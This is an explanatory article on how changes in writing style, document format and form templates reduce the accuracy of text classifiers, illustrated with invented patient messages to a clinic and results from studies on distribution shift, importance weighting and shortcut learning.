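# How changes in writing style and document format degrade text classifiers in use

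## How a text classifier turns a document into a decision

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts documents into a fixed set of categories. It takes in a document and returns a label, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", or a score that determines the label. Hospitals use classifiers to prioritize patients' messages, schools use them to mark essays, and online services use them to block abusive posts. Developers build most classifiers by training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels that people gave to a set of example documents. If later documents differ from those examples in wording or layout (one form of what statisticians call distribution shift), the classifier may become less accurate even though the subject matter is the same.

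Patient messages are a good example because clinics already act on classifiers' output at scale. Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* describes a system at the American health-care group that labelled about three-quarters of nearly 5 million messages over five months of 2023. Regional staff resolved 1.5 million of the messages before they reached a doctor's inbox.

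### One message in four versions

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic about tightness in the chest. All four versions of the message below are invented, and each should lead the clinic to phone the patient at once.

| Version | What arrives at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Plain | I have had chest tightness since this morning and my left arm is weak. Should I come in today? |
| Other style | hey, my chests been rly tight since this morning n my left arm is weak, shld i come in today?? |
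| Other format | The plain text, with a dash and a new line before each part of the sentence |
| Other template | MESSAGE TO CARE TEAM. Do not use this form in an emergency or for severe symptoms. Your message: (the plain text follows) |

Content is the information in a document that bears on the correct label. In this message, it is the tight chest, the weak arm and the time of onset. Style is how a writer words the same content, including tone, dialect, formality, spelling and sentence length. Format is how the same words are presented, including whitespace, headings, separators, the order of parts and the file type. A template is the text and structure supplied by a form or record system rather than the writer. The notice about emergencies in the last version is part of a template, and it would also appear above a request for a repeat prescription.

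### From characters to numbers

Processing begins with text extraction. A portal message arrives as plain text, but a fax arrives as an image, so software has to recognise the letters in it (optical character recognition, or OCR). A PDF file may hold characters and their positions on the page without a reliable reading order. Wording matters little at this stage, but a new layout can cause the software to run two columns together, lose a heading, or split "tightness" into "tight-" and "ness" at a line break.

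Many systems then clean the text. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, worked with 280 messages from one health system in Illinois. They converted the messages to lower case, normalised the punctuation and removed very common words, but kept "please", "thank" and "thanks" because hospital staff had advised them that urgent requests tend to be blunter. The advice may well be right on average, but it also means that a polite message about chest pain contains a cue for the wrong label.

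Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID, which a language model uses to look up a vector, the list of numbers it computes with. Small differences in the text can change the IDs. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that the LLaMA-3 tokenizer keeps "Running" as one token but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes vocabularies that contain the same word with and without a leading space, as two tokens with different IDs and vectors.

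Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, measured how much such changes reduce accuracy. They trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers and gave them easy multiple-choice questions, first clean and then altered. In English, typos, spacing faults, OCR errors and look-alike characters reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 15 per cent relative to the clean questions. Decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters, reduced it by 53 per cent. One model lost only 11 per cent on the decorative characters because its tokenizer converts them to plain ones before splitting the text. The models were small and were completing sentences about general knowledge, so the percentages do not transfer to a clinic. The mechanism still applies there, because a damaged familiar word breaks into pieces that seldom occurred together in training.

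Length matters too. Shifa and colleagues cut each input to their fine-tuned models at 256 tokens. If a form starts with a long notice, a limit like this may cut off the end of the patient's own text.

### Three kinds of model

A word-count model ignores word order and represents a document as a long list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. Under the common weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a word's number rises with its count in the document and falls with the share of training documents that contain it. Logistic regression then multiplies each number *x* by a learned weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

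score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Invented weights can show how the four versions score. Let *b* be −3, and let the weights be +1.6 for "chest", +1.9 for "tightness", +1.1 for "weak", +2.4 for "emergency", +1.8 for "severe", −0.8 for "thanks" and zero for everything else. For simplicity, let *x* be 1 when a word is present. The plain message then sums to 1.6 and scores 0.83. The casual one scores 0.13 because "chests" and "tight" have zero weight. Dashes and new lines leave the score at 0.83, though a line break inside "tightness" would lower it to 0.43. The notice on the form adds 4.2 to the sum of every message, so a request for a repeat prescription that ends in "thanks" rises from 0.02 to 0.60.

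Developers can reduce the spelling problem by counting short character sequences, so that "chests" shares most of its pieces with "chest". *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) did this for German, which has long compounds. These old methods remain competitive. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached 89.9 per cent accuracy over six tasks, compared with 84.2 per cent for a fine-tuned neural model, although each TF-IDF classifier had the advantage of training on its own task's examples.

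A fine-tuned encoder is a neural network that computes a vector for each token using the tokens around it, so "weak" can have different vectors in "my arm is weak" and "a weak signal". Developers first train the network on a large body of general text, then adjust it on labelled examples of the task. For *Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages*, clinicians sorted 14,537 messages by whether they reported a COVID-19 infection, and researchers used them to fine-tune and test BERT, the best-known encoder. Context helps with paraphrase, but the text used in the initial training still affects how the encoder performs. Shifa and colleagues suggest that BioBERT, trained on biomedical articles, and ClinicalBERT, trained on hospital notes, did worse than they had hoped partly because patients write informally. Encoders are still widely used because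 they are cheaper and faster. On four standard benchmarks in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), they matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered faster.

A prompted large language model (LLM) needs no training on the task. The developer writes an instruction, puts the patient's message after it, and asks for "yes" or "no". Some systems return only that word, while others use the probability that the model assigns to it. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) ask whether one message should come before another and take the probability of "YES". Because the order of the messages can affect the answer, they repeat the question with the two swapped and subtract one probability from the other. The instruction and its layout are also part of the input, so a developer who tidies the prompt changes the classifier. *Autoscoring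 Anticlimax* (2026) reports that adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt led to very different generated documents, though that test involved free writing, not labels.

The best kind of classifier depends heavily on the messages. On the 280 from Illinois, accuracy at detecting urgency was 76 per cent for TF-IDF, 79 for fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, 71 for fine-tuned BioBERT and 90 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested newer models on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. When prompted to err towards escalation, GPT-5.5 found 53 of these, Claude Opus 4.7 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.

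### Score, threshold and action

A threshold turns the score into a decision. At 0.5, the clinic's system flags the plain message but not the casual one. Developers usually choose the threshold using old documents and don't change it afterwards. This choice strongly affects how a system behaves. In the study by Basu and colleagues, one TF-IDF model at its chosen threshold caught 160 of the 165 hazards but flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages. With a higher threshold, it would have caught 141 hazards and flagged about 1,460 messages. With an even higher one, it would have caught 68 and flagged fewer than 600. When an LLM returned only a yes or no, there was no threshold to adjust.

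In the last step, the system acts on the classifier's score. A tool at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California moves messages that look serious to the top of the inbox. Permanente Medicine puts its accuracy at 81 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the system it replaced, and TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that replies came nearly 17 hours sooner. If a change of wording lowers a message's score, the message stays further down the list, where it looks like any other waiting message.

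### What the accuracy figures measure

A clinic cannot tell from an accuracy of 81 per cent how many urgent messages stayed at the bottom of the queue. It needs several measures for that, which a single table of invented numbers can define. In this example, a classifier scores 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent, and flags those that score above 0.5. The clinic then changes its form, and the classifier scores the same messages in the new layout.

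| Score | Urgent, old form | Not urgent, old form | Urgent, new form | Not urgent, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 72 | 8 | 62 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 880 | 20 | 885 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. With the old form it is 97.0 per cent: 90 urgent messages flagged and 880 others left alone. The false negative rate is the share of true positive cases that the model misses, 10 in 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 20 in 900, or 2.2 per cent. (Medical papers often report sensitivity, also called recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

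With the new form, accuracy falls by half a percentage point to 96.5 per cent, a drop that few people would investigate, but the false negative rate doubles to 20 per cent. Accuracy changes so little because urgent messages are only a tenth of the total. Ten more misses lower it by one percentage point, and five fewer false alarms raise it by half a point.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random urgent message scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Scoring at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not have changed if the new form had lowered every score by the same amount, even though urgent messages would have fallen below the threshold.

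Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If the score is the probability that a message is urgent, about 60 per cent of the messages that score 0.60 should be urgent, and with the old form 18 of 30 are. The old form also fits at the bottom of the scale, where 10 of 890 messages are urgent, close to the predicted 1 per cent. With the new form, 20 of 905 are urgent, more than twice the predicted risk.

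Real data can be more imbalanced than this. In the Medicaid study, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 91.4 per cent of the messages correctly but missed 162 of the 165 hazards. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 91.75 per cent. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy as a measure when one class is much larger than the other, as in hazard detection.

### Brittleness

A classifier is brittle when a change that should not matter produces a large change in its output, such as the fall from 0.83 to 0.13 for the casual version of the chest message. Measuring brittleness requires the same content in at least two forms. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small edits to test sentences, had people check whether the correct label was still the same, and compared the model's results pair by pair. Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the model is right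 on one version and wrong on the other. It includes pairs where the edit made the model right, since the model was also relying on the wording in those cases. When eight models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, a shift to casual English changed the result in 15.8 per cent of pairs on average, and changes of punctuation did so in 2.5 per cent. The measure is coarse for a system with a threshold, because it counts a drift from 0.51 to 0.49 but overlooks a drop from 0.95 to 0.55.

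A model that scores all four versions of the chest message at 0.1 is dangerously wrong, but it is not brittle, because its score doesn't change with the wording. Much of the failure on the Medicaid messages may be ordinary error of this kind. The best AUROC there was 0.61, so the scores barely separated hazards from harmless messages. Each real message existed in only one wording, so the miss rates don't measure how much the wording contributed. A model is also not brittle when its output changes because the content did, as when a patient adds the word "not".

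An attacker exploits the same weakness deliberately, searching for an edit that will get a message past a filter, often by trying many variants or by using the model's gradients to find the most damaging one. A clinic that redesigns its form isn't trying to fool the classifier, but its change affects every message at once. Ordinary changes are also at least as hard a test. In most of the tasks that Otmakhova and colleagues tried, fluent rewording disrupted the models more often than scrambled letters and stray punctuation did.

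## Kinds of distribution shift, and why test accuracy may not carry over

Developers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by testing it on labelled documents held out from the same collection as the training documents. Documents that arrive later may differ from these in several ways, each of which affects the classifier differently.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be a document and Y its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of document and label, and there are two ways to factor it:

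P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each document occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the document. In the other factorisation, P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of documents with that label. The usual definitions of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic takes on younger patients, so more of its messages are in casual English, but a tight chest is still urgent however the patient spells it.
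- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The clinic opens a phone line for emergencies, and urgent messages fall from 10 per cent of the inbox to 2 per cent. Those that still arrive read like the earlier ones.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. The clinic decides that any fever during chemotherapy now needs a call the same day, so a message that used to be routine becomes urgent.

The definitions overlap in borderline cases. An ambiguous message such as "I feel a bit odd" is less likely to be urgent after the phone line opens, so label shift changes P(Y|X) for that message even though nobody has changed the rule.

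The effect of label shift is easy to calculate because the false negative and false positive rates stay the same. The invented classifier flagged 90 of 100 urgent messages and 20 of 900 others, so 82 per cent of its flags were right. If the share of urgent messages falls from 10 to 2 per cent, the classifier flags 18 of 20 urgent messages and about 22 of 980 others, so only 45 per cent of its flags are right. Its accuracy still rises, from 97.0 to 97.6 per cent. Calibration gets worse, because only about 22 per cent of the messages that score 0.60 are now urgent, down from 60 per cent.

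### A form that changes two things at once

Real changes often fit more than one definition. Suppose nurses at a clinic used to type a note after talking to each patient, and mentioned chest pain only if it seemed to matter. The clinic then introduces an intake form. A receptionist asks about chest pain at check-in, and the form prints "CHEST PAIN: YES" for anyone who reports it.

The wording of the notes has changed, so P(X) has changed. Symptoms are also recorded at a different point, so the notes now mention pain that a nurse would have attributed to a pulled muscle and left out. Suppose that under the old system, 60 of every 100 notes mentioning chest pain were urgent. For the same patients, the new form produces 240 such notes, including the same 60 urgent cases. The probability of urgency given a mention falls from 0.60 to 0.25. This is concept shift, even though neither the patients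 nor the doctors' idea of an emergency has changed.

Diagnosing concept shift here depends on treating the nurse's phrase and the printed line "CHEST PAIN: YES" as the same input. No old note contained that exact line, so the training data has no P(Y|X) for it to compare with the new one. Treating the two as the same is a judgement about meaning, but it is also roughly how a word-count model works, since both contain "chest" and "pain".

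The two shifts need different remedies. To deal with the wording, the clinic could copy old notes into the new layout, keep their labels and retrain. A model trained on those copies would still learn that a printed YES means a 60 per cent chance of urgency, so the change of timing requires fresh labels. Testing the original model on the copies would also help to separate the two effects. Any loss of accuracy on the copies comes from the layout, and any further loss on real new notes comes from something else, probably the timing. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) presents a statistical method for dividing up such a loss by reweighting the old data to imitate one change at a time. The method assumes that everything in the new data could also have occurred in the old data, which is not true of a newly printed line.

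### The argument from held-out accuracy

When a developer offers a test result as evidence that a classifier will work, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The classifier labelled 97 per cent of the held-out documents correctly.
2. Documents in use come from the same source as the held-out ones, in the same proportions.
3. The labels mean the same thing in use as they did in the test.
4. The clinic acts at the same threshold.
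5. Therefore the classifier will label about 97 per cent of documents correctly in use.

If *n* test documents are drawn independently from the same distribution as the documents in use, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the test error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 documents, measured accuracy has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within 4.3 percentage points of true accuracy. This guarantee does not hold across domains, meaning sources of documents with different distributions (*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, 2018). Testing on 100,000 old messages would narrow the margin to less than half a percentage point but would not make the result more relevant to a new form.

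Covariate shift violates the premise that the documents come from the same source. So does label shift, because it changes the proportions of urgent and routine messages. Concept shift violates the premise that the labels mean the same thing. The threshold premise fails when someone moves the threshold or a supplier's update rescales the scores. Label shift can also mean that an unchanged threshold is no longer justified. After the phone line opens, the clinic still flags messages that score 0.60, but most of them are no longer urgent.

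Moving the threshold does not always restore performance. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes models that predict whether a conference will accept a research paper. One of them, trained on papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, recognised 69.2 per cent of accepted papers and 67.4 per cent of rejected ones in its own held-out set. On a wider collection of preprints, it recognised only 50.1 per cent of accepted papers but 78.2 per cent of rejected ones, so overall accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 64.2 per cent. *PaperScorer* rules out an overly strict threshold as the explanation. The model did as well as before on the 105 ICLR papers in the wider collection, so the change of collection alone did no measurable harm, though the sample is small.

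### Is covariate shift harmless?

Covariate shift can lower a classifier's accuracy even though the correct label for each text stays the same. Models learn from limited data and tend to make more errors on kinds of text that were rare in training. A model that had learned P(Y|X) for every possible text would avoid this problem, but its average accuracy could still fall if more of the new texts were ambiguous.

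Suppose 95 per cent of the training messages were formal and 5 per cent casual, and the model mislabels 3 per cent of formal messages and 30 per cent of casual ones. Its overall error on that mix is 4.35 per cent. If casual messages rise to half of the inbox, its error rises to 16.5 per cent, although neither the model nor the rule for labelling messages has changed.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites a similar real case. In earlier work by Cohen and Ruths, classifiers of political leaning were more than 90 per cent accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but barely 65 per cent on tweets by regular users. Some of that gap may have a different cause, since regular users' tweets probably contain less evidence of their politics.

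Other inputs never occur in training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an example from Amazon reviews. They think a single rule that gives positive words a high positive weight and negative words a high negative one would probably work well for every type of product. But reviews of books and of kitchenware have very different vocabularies, so a classifier trained on book reviews may never learn that "defective" counts against a deep fryer.

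### Importance weighting

If developers know how the mix of documents has changed, they can sometimes correct for it without new labels. The standard method, importance weighting, goes back to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. It gives each training document a weight:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_use(x) and p_train(x) are the probabilities of the document in use and in training. A kind of document that is three times as common in use counts three times as much. The method works because the training probability cancels out:

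Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · error(x) = Σ p_use(x) · error(x)

In the example above, each casual message gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each formal one 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The weighted error on the old messages is then 0.95 × 0.53 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 × 30 = 16.5 per cent, which is the true error in use. Developers can apply the same weights during training, so that mistakes on casual messages count more. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains that the calculation is simpler for label shift because the weight depends only on the label. When urgent messages fall from 10 to 2 per cent, each one gets a weight of 0.2.

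Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, note that the guarantees of importance weighting depend on an assumption about how training and use differ. For covariate shift, part of that assumption is that any document with a positive probability in use also had one in training (*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, 2017). A new template violates this condition. Suppose 40 per cent of notes now arrive under a heading that no training note contained. Their weight would be a positive number divided by zero, and there is no training note to apply it to. The weighted sum therefore covers only the 60 per cent of notes on the old form. If the model's error is 5 per cent on the old form and 50 per cent on the new one, the true error is 23 per cent, but the weighted sum is 3 per cent.

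The software may not report a problem. Developers rarely know the two probabilities, so they often estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to tell old documents from new ones. In this example, that method would give every old note a weight of about 0.6, which looks ordinary. The only clue would be that the weights average 0.6 when they should average 1.

Rare texts also cause problems for importance weighting. If casual messages were one in a thousand in training and are half of the inbox now, each gets a weight of 500. A training set of 1,000 messages would contain about one casual message, which would carry half of the total weight, so the model might learn more about that one patient's habits than about casual English. *Mandoline* (2021), which uses importance weighting to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data, identifies complex, high-dimensional data as another difficulty.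 This applies to most text, because long documents almost never recur word for word and developers have to compare them by chosen features instead.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extend importance weighting to inputs that the training data does not cover. They split a validation set into documents that resemble the training data and documents that do not. They then weight the training data to match the first group and train directly on the second. To apply this to a new template, the clinic has to label some notes on the new form.

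### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. For a classifier *h* that chooses between two labels:

error_use(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½d + λ

The first term is the classifier's error in the domain it was trained on.

The second term, ½d, measures how much the old and new documents differ in ways that the chosen type of classifier can detect. Any two classifiers of that type disagree at some rate on the old documents and at some rate on the new ones, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. If some pair disagrees on 4 per cent of old notes and 34 per cent of new ones, ½d is at least 0.30.

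The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve on the old and new documents. It is large when no such classifier does well on both, as can happen under concept shift.

The proof is short. Call the best joint classifier h*. On the new documents, *h* can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. Moving to the old documents changes their rate of disagreement by at most ½d. And on the old documents, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound. (A full version includes another term for the uncertainty of estimating *d* from a finite sample.)

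The bound is more useful for warning that accuracy may fall than for predicting how far. Developers can approximate *d* by training a classifier to tell old documents from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the distance. If a clinic starts printing its new address at the top of each note, a word-count model can separate old notes from new ones perfectly, so ½d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent. The bound is this high even if the classifier that flags urgent notes gives every word of the address zero weight and makes the same decisions as before.

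The researchers acknowledged this looseness when they tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five types of product. With clothing as the new domain, the estimated distance from books or DVDs was by itself well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They said their calculated curves were not meant to give the true error's numerical value. Still, the more distant product types produced higher errors on clothing, so the distance was useful for ranking them.

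A low distance between domains does not guarantee a low error in the new one, because λ may still be high, and estimating λ requires labels from the new domain. For the reviews, the researchers judged λ small enough to ignore. It is harder to ignore for the intake form, because "chest pain" should raise a flag in the old notes but not in the new ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that, in general, bringing two sets of documents closer together can fail if no classifier has a low error on both.

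### Measured losses in new domains

In theory, distribution shift can cause anything from no loss of accuracy to complete failure, and experiments have found a wide range of results. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, searched 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 for pairings of a training set with a different test set, and kept 101 of them. They fine-tuned 19 language models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and compared their scores inside and outside the training domain. In 14 pairings, at least one model scored over 90 per cent inside the training domain and lost no more than 3 points outside it.

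The table gives some of their results for two tasks, sentiment (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy inside domain (%) | Accuracy outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Sentiment | Full film reviews | Amazon product reviews | 92.4 | 94.9 |
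| Sentiment | Full film reviews | Tweets | 89.1 | 81.3 |
| Inference | Several genres of English | Dialogue | 81.7 | 66.9 |

These results are close to best cases, because each row shows the model that lost the least. A developer without labels from the new domain can't choose a model that way. The results still show that a change of domain need not cause a loss, and that moving between kinds of review is much easier than moving from reviews to tweets.

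The models in that comparison are now old, but newer work still finds large drops in accuracy. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) separates the results by kind of shift. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was 91.1 per cent accurate on the main set of tasks, 55.4 per cent on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, and 60.2 per cent on a set of financial tweets. These two drops overstate the effect of unfamiliar text, because both new sets offer many more possible answers and are harder to begin with. A change in how common the labels were did not lower accuracy, and new categories lowered it by 4 to 5 points.

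Differences in labelling can add to the loss. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) tested models that sort exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. The researchers trained models on one of five collections and tested them on the other four. The models did not carry over reliably, with the only exception being a gain of 0.02 in F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are right. The researchers attributed this to the categories being subjective and dependent on the instructor and the context. If two instructors would label the same question differently, that is concept shift, and accounting for differences in wording would not fix it. *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026), which covers finding discussions of software design, also points to differences between datasets' labelling guidelines. Such comparisons change the topic, the writers and the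 labellers together, so they can't show how much of a loss comes from style or format.

The drop in performance also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared detectors on two benchmarks, PAN CLEF and COLING. One detector trained on PAN CLEF scored an F1 of 96.9 on that benchmark and 67.2 on COLING. Detectors trained on COLING scored between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, about the same as on their own benchmark. The researchers suggest that COLING's texts are more varied, which makes it both a harder test and better training material. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also found that more varied training data can help. Its models for Marathi, an Indian language, did noticeably worse outside the single domain they were trained on, and training on several domains reduced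 the problem. Choosing domains that complemented each other helped more than adding more domains.

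## Why classifiers learn style, and when that is a mistake

A change of style can lower a classifier's accuracy only if the classifier's scores depend on style. Training tends to create this dependence because it rewards the use of any feature that correlates with the labels.

Logistic regression shows how this happens. Let *y* be 1 for an urgent message and 0 for a routine one, and let *p* be the model's current score. At each step, training changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average, over the training messages, of

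(y − p) · x

where *x* is the feature's value. The weight rises if the feature tends to appear in messages that the model scores too low, and falls if it tends to appear in messages that the model scores too high. The formula contains nothing about why the feature goes with the label. Neural networks learn by an extended version of the same calculation.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. Style can become a shortcut when groups of writers differ both in how they write and in which labels their texts receive. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2024) gives the example of beer reviews in which professional critics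 write more formally and give lower ratings than ordinary drinkers. A model trained on these reviews may score a favourable review too low because it is written formally.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose half of a clinic's training messages are urgent. Most of the urgent ones came from a phone app, where patients type casually, and most of the routine ones came from a web form, where patients write in full sentences. A content cue, whether the message mentions a serious symptom, predicts the correct label 85 per cent of the time. A style cue, whether the message is casual, does so 95 per cent of the time. Each cue is equally reliable for urgent and routine messages, and the two are independent given the label, so casual urgent messages mention serious symptoms as often as formal urgent ones.

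Under these assumptions, the best weight for each cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

content: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

style: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

Each cue counts as +1 if it points to "urgent" and −1 if it points to "routine". A casual message with no serious symptom scores 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, which gives a 0.77 probability of urgency. A formal message about chest pain gets a probability of 0.23, so it is not flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The model follows the style cue whenever the style and symptom cues disagree.

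The clinic then moves all its patients to the phone app, and style no longer has any connection with urgency.

| The two cues | Share of messages in training | Model correct in training | Share after the change | Model correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 81.5% | 99.1% | 50% | 85% |
| Disagree | 18.5% | 77.0% | 50% | 15% |
| All messages | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 50, which is chance, while a model that used only the content cue would have stayed at 85. The content cue still has its weight of 1.73, but it never changes a decision. The model is also now badly calibrated: when the two cues disagree, it is still 77 per cent confident but right only 15 per cent of the time. If the style cue had reversed and been right only 5 per cent of the time, accuracy would have fallen to 5 per cent. A held-out test on old messages would not have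 revealed the problem, because the model that depends on style would have scored 95 per cent and the content-only model 85.

More content cues reduce the damage. If the model has a second content cue that is also right 85 per cent of the time and independent of the others, the two content cues have a combined weight of 3.47. This is more than the weight of style, so style decides only when the two content cues disagree. The model is 96.5 per cent accurate in training and 85 per cent accurate once style is uninformative. A model that used only the two content cues, and guessed at random when they disagreed, would also be 85 per cent accurate.

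### Shortcuts in real and altered texts

Ordinary datasets contain stylistic cues that nobody planted. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, deleted everything from a set of texts except stop words (common words such as "and", "of" and "the") and shuffled what remained. BERT, fine-tuned on the result, correctly classified reviews as positive or negative 77 per cent of the time on Yelp and 69 per cent on the film site IMDB, where guessing would score 50. On four other tasks it scored between 58 and 63. Some of this accuracy may come from content rather than style, because the standard stop-word list they used includes "not" and "very".

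A cue can be available without having much effect on a model that sees the whole text. When Liusie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on complete IMDB reviews and applied it to tweets, its decisions showed only a mild bias towards the stop words typical of positive reviews. A network of the same design trained from random weights was more biased, and its accuracy fell further, from 88.2 per cent on IMDB to 59.1 per cent on tweets, compared with a fall from 94.2 to 71.2 per cent for BERT. This suggests that pretraining on general text offers some protection.

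Zhou and colleagues planted shortcuts deliberately so that they could control their strength. They used three kinds:

- Occurrence: a word such as "honestly", one of its synonyms, or the name of a country or city appears more often with some labels than with others.
- Style: the text is formal or casual, or imitates Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- Concept: a review of how a beer feels in the mouth also discusses its smell or appearance.

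For the style shortcuts, the language model Llama 2 70B rewrote Yelp reviews and short online comments labelled with emotions. In the training data, the chance that a review was formal rose with its rating, from zero for one star to 100 per cent for five stars. One test set kept this pattern and the other reversed it. A model that ignored style should score about the same on both. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, as a percentage.

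| Model | Yelp ratings, pattern kept | Yelp ratings, pattern reversed | Emotions, pattern kept | Emotions, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.2 | 39.7 | 80.5 | 31.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.6 | 39.5 | 73.5 | 42.1 |

Larger and newer models were not consistently more robust. On the Yelp ratings, Llama 3 8B lost far more performance than Llama 2 7B, and Llama 2 13B also did worse than Llama 2 7B. The researchers suggest that better models may also be better at picking up subtle cues. Three training methods designed to resist shortcuts each helped in some cases, but none worked against every kind of shortcut.

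These models are now several generations old. The test was also severe, because real changes more often weaken a pattern than reverse it. When the researchers planted weaker shortcuts, the losses shrank in most cases. They also warn that rewriting may have changed the correct rating of some middling reviews, though this is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 to 50 points.

Templates can act in a similar way. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on questions in which one attribute of a person, such as profession, tended to appear in a fixed template, then tried to detect the models' false answers. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, had an AUROC of about 1 when template and attribute were not linked. Its performance fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

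### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Most of the models discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate P(Y|X) directly. A generative classifier estimates P(X|Y), the distribution of documents with each label, and combines it with P(Y). Some researchers have argued, mostly from experiments with images, that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts.

The two-cue example gives no reason to expect this. A generative model that had learned exactly how often each cue occurs in urgent and routine messages would produce the same weights, 1.73 and 2.94, by Bayes' rule. Any difference must come from how the two kinds of model learn from limited data.

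In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that generative text classifiers did worse than discriminative ones when writing style stopped predicting the label. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. In the training data with the strongest link between style and label, 90 per cent of the positive sentences were in slang and 90 per cent of the negative ones were Shakespearean. They assigned the styles at random in the test data. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and style, was about 27 per cent for BERT, a discriminative model, and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2.

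The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90 per cent for both models. If the four groups were of similar size, that figure cannot come from the same test, because one group with zero accuracy would limit overall accuracy to 75 per cent at most. It probably describes data in which style still matched sentiment.

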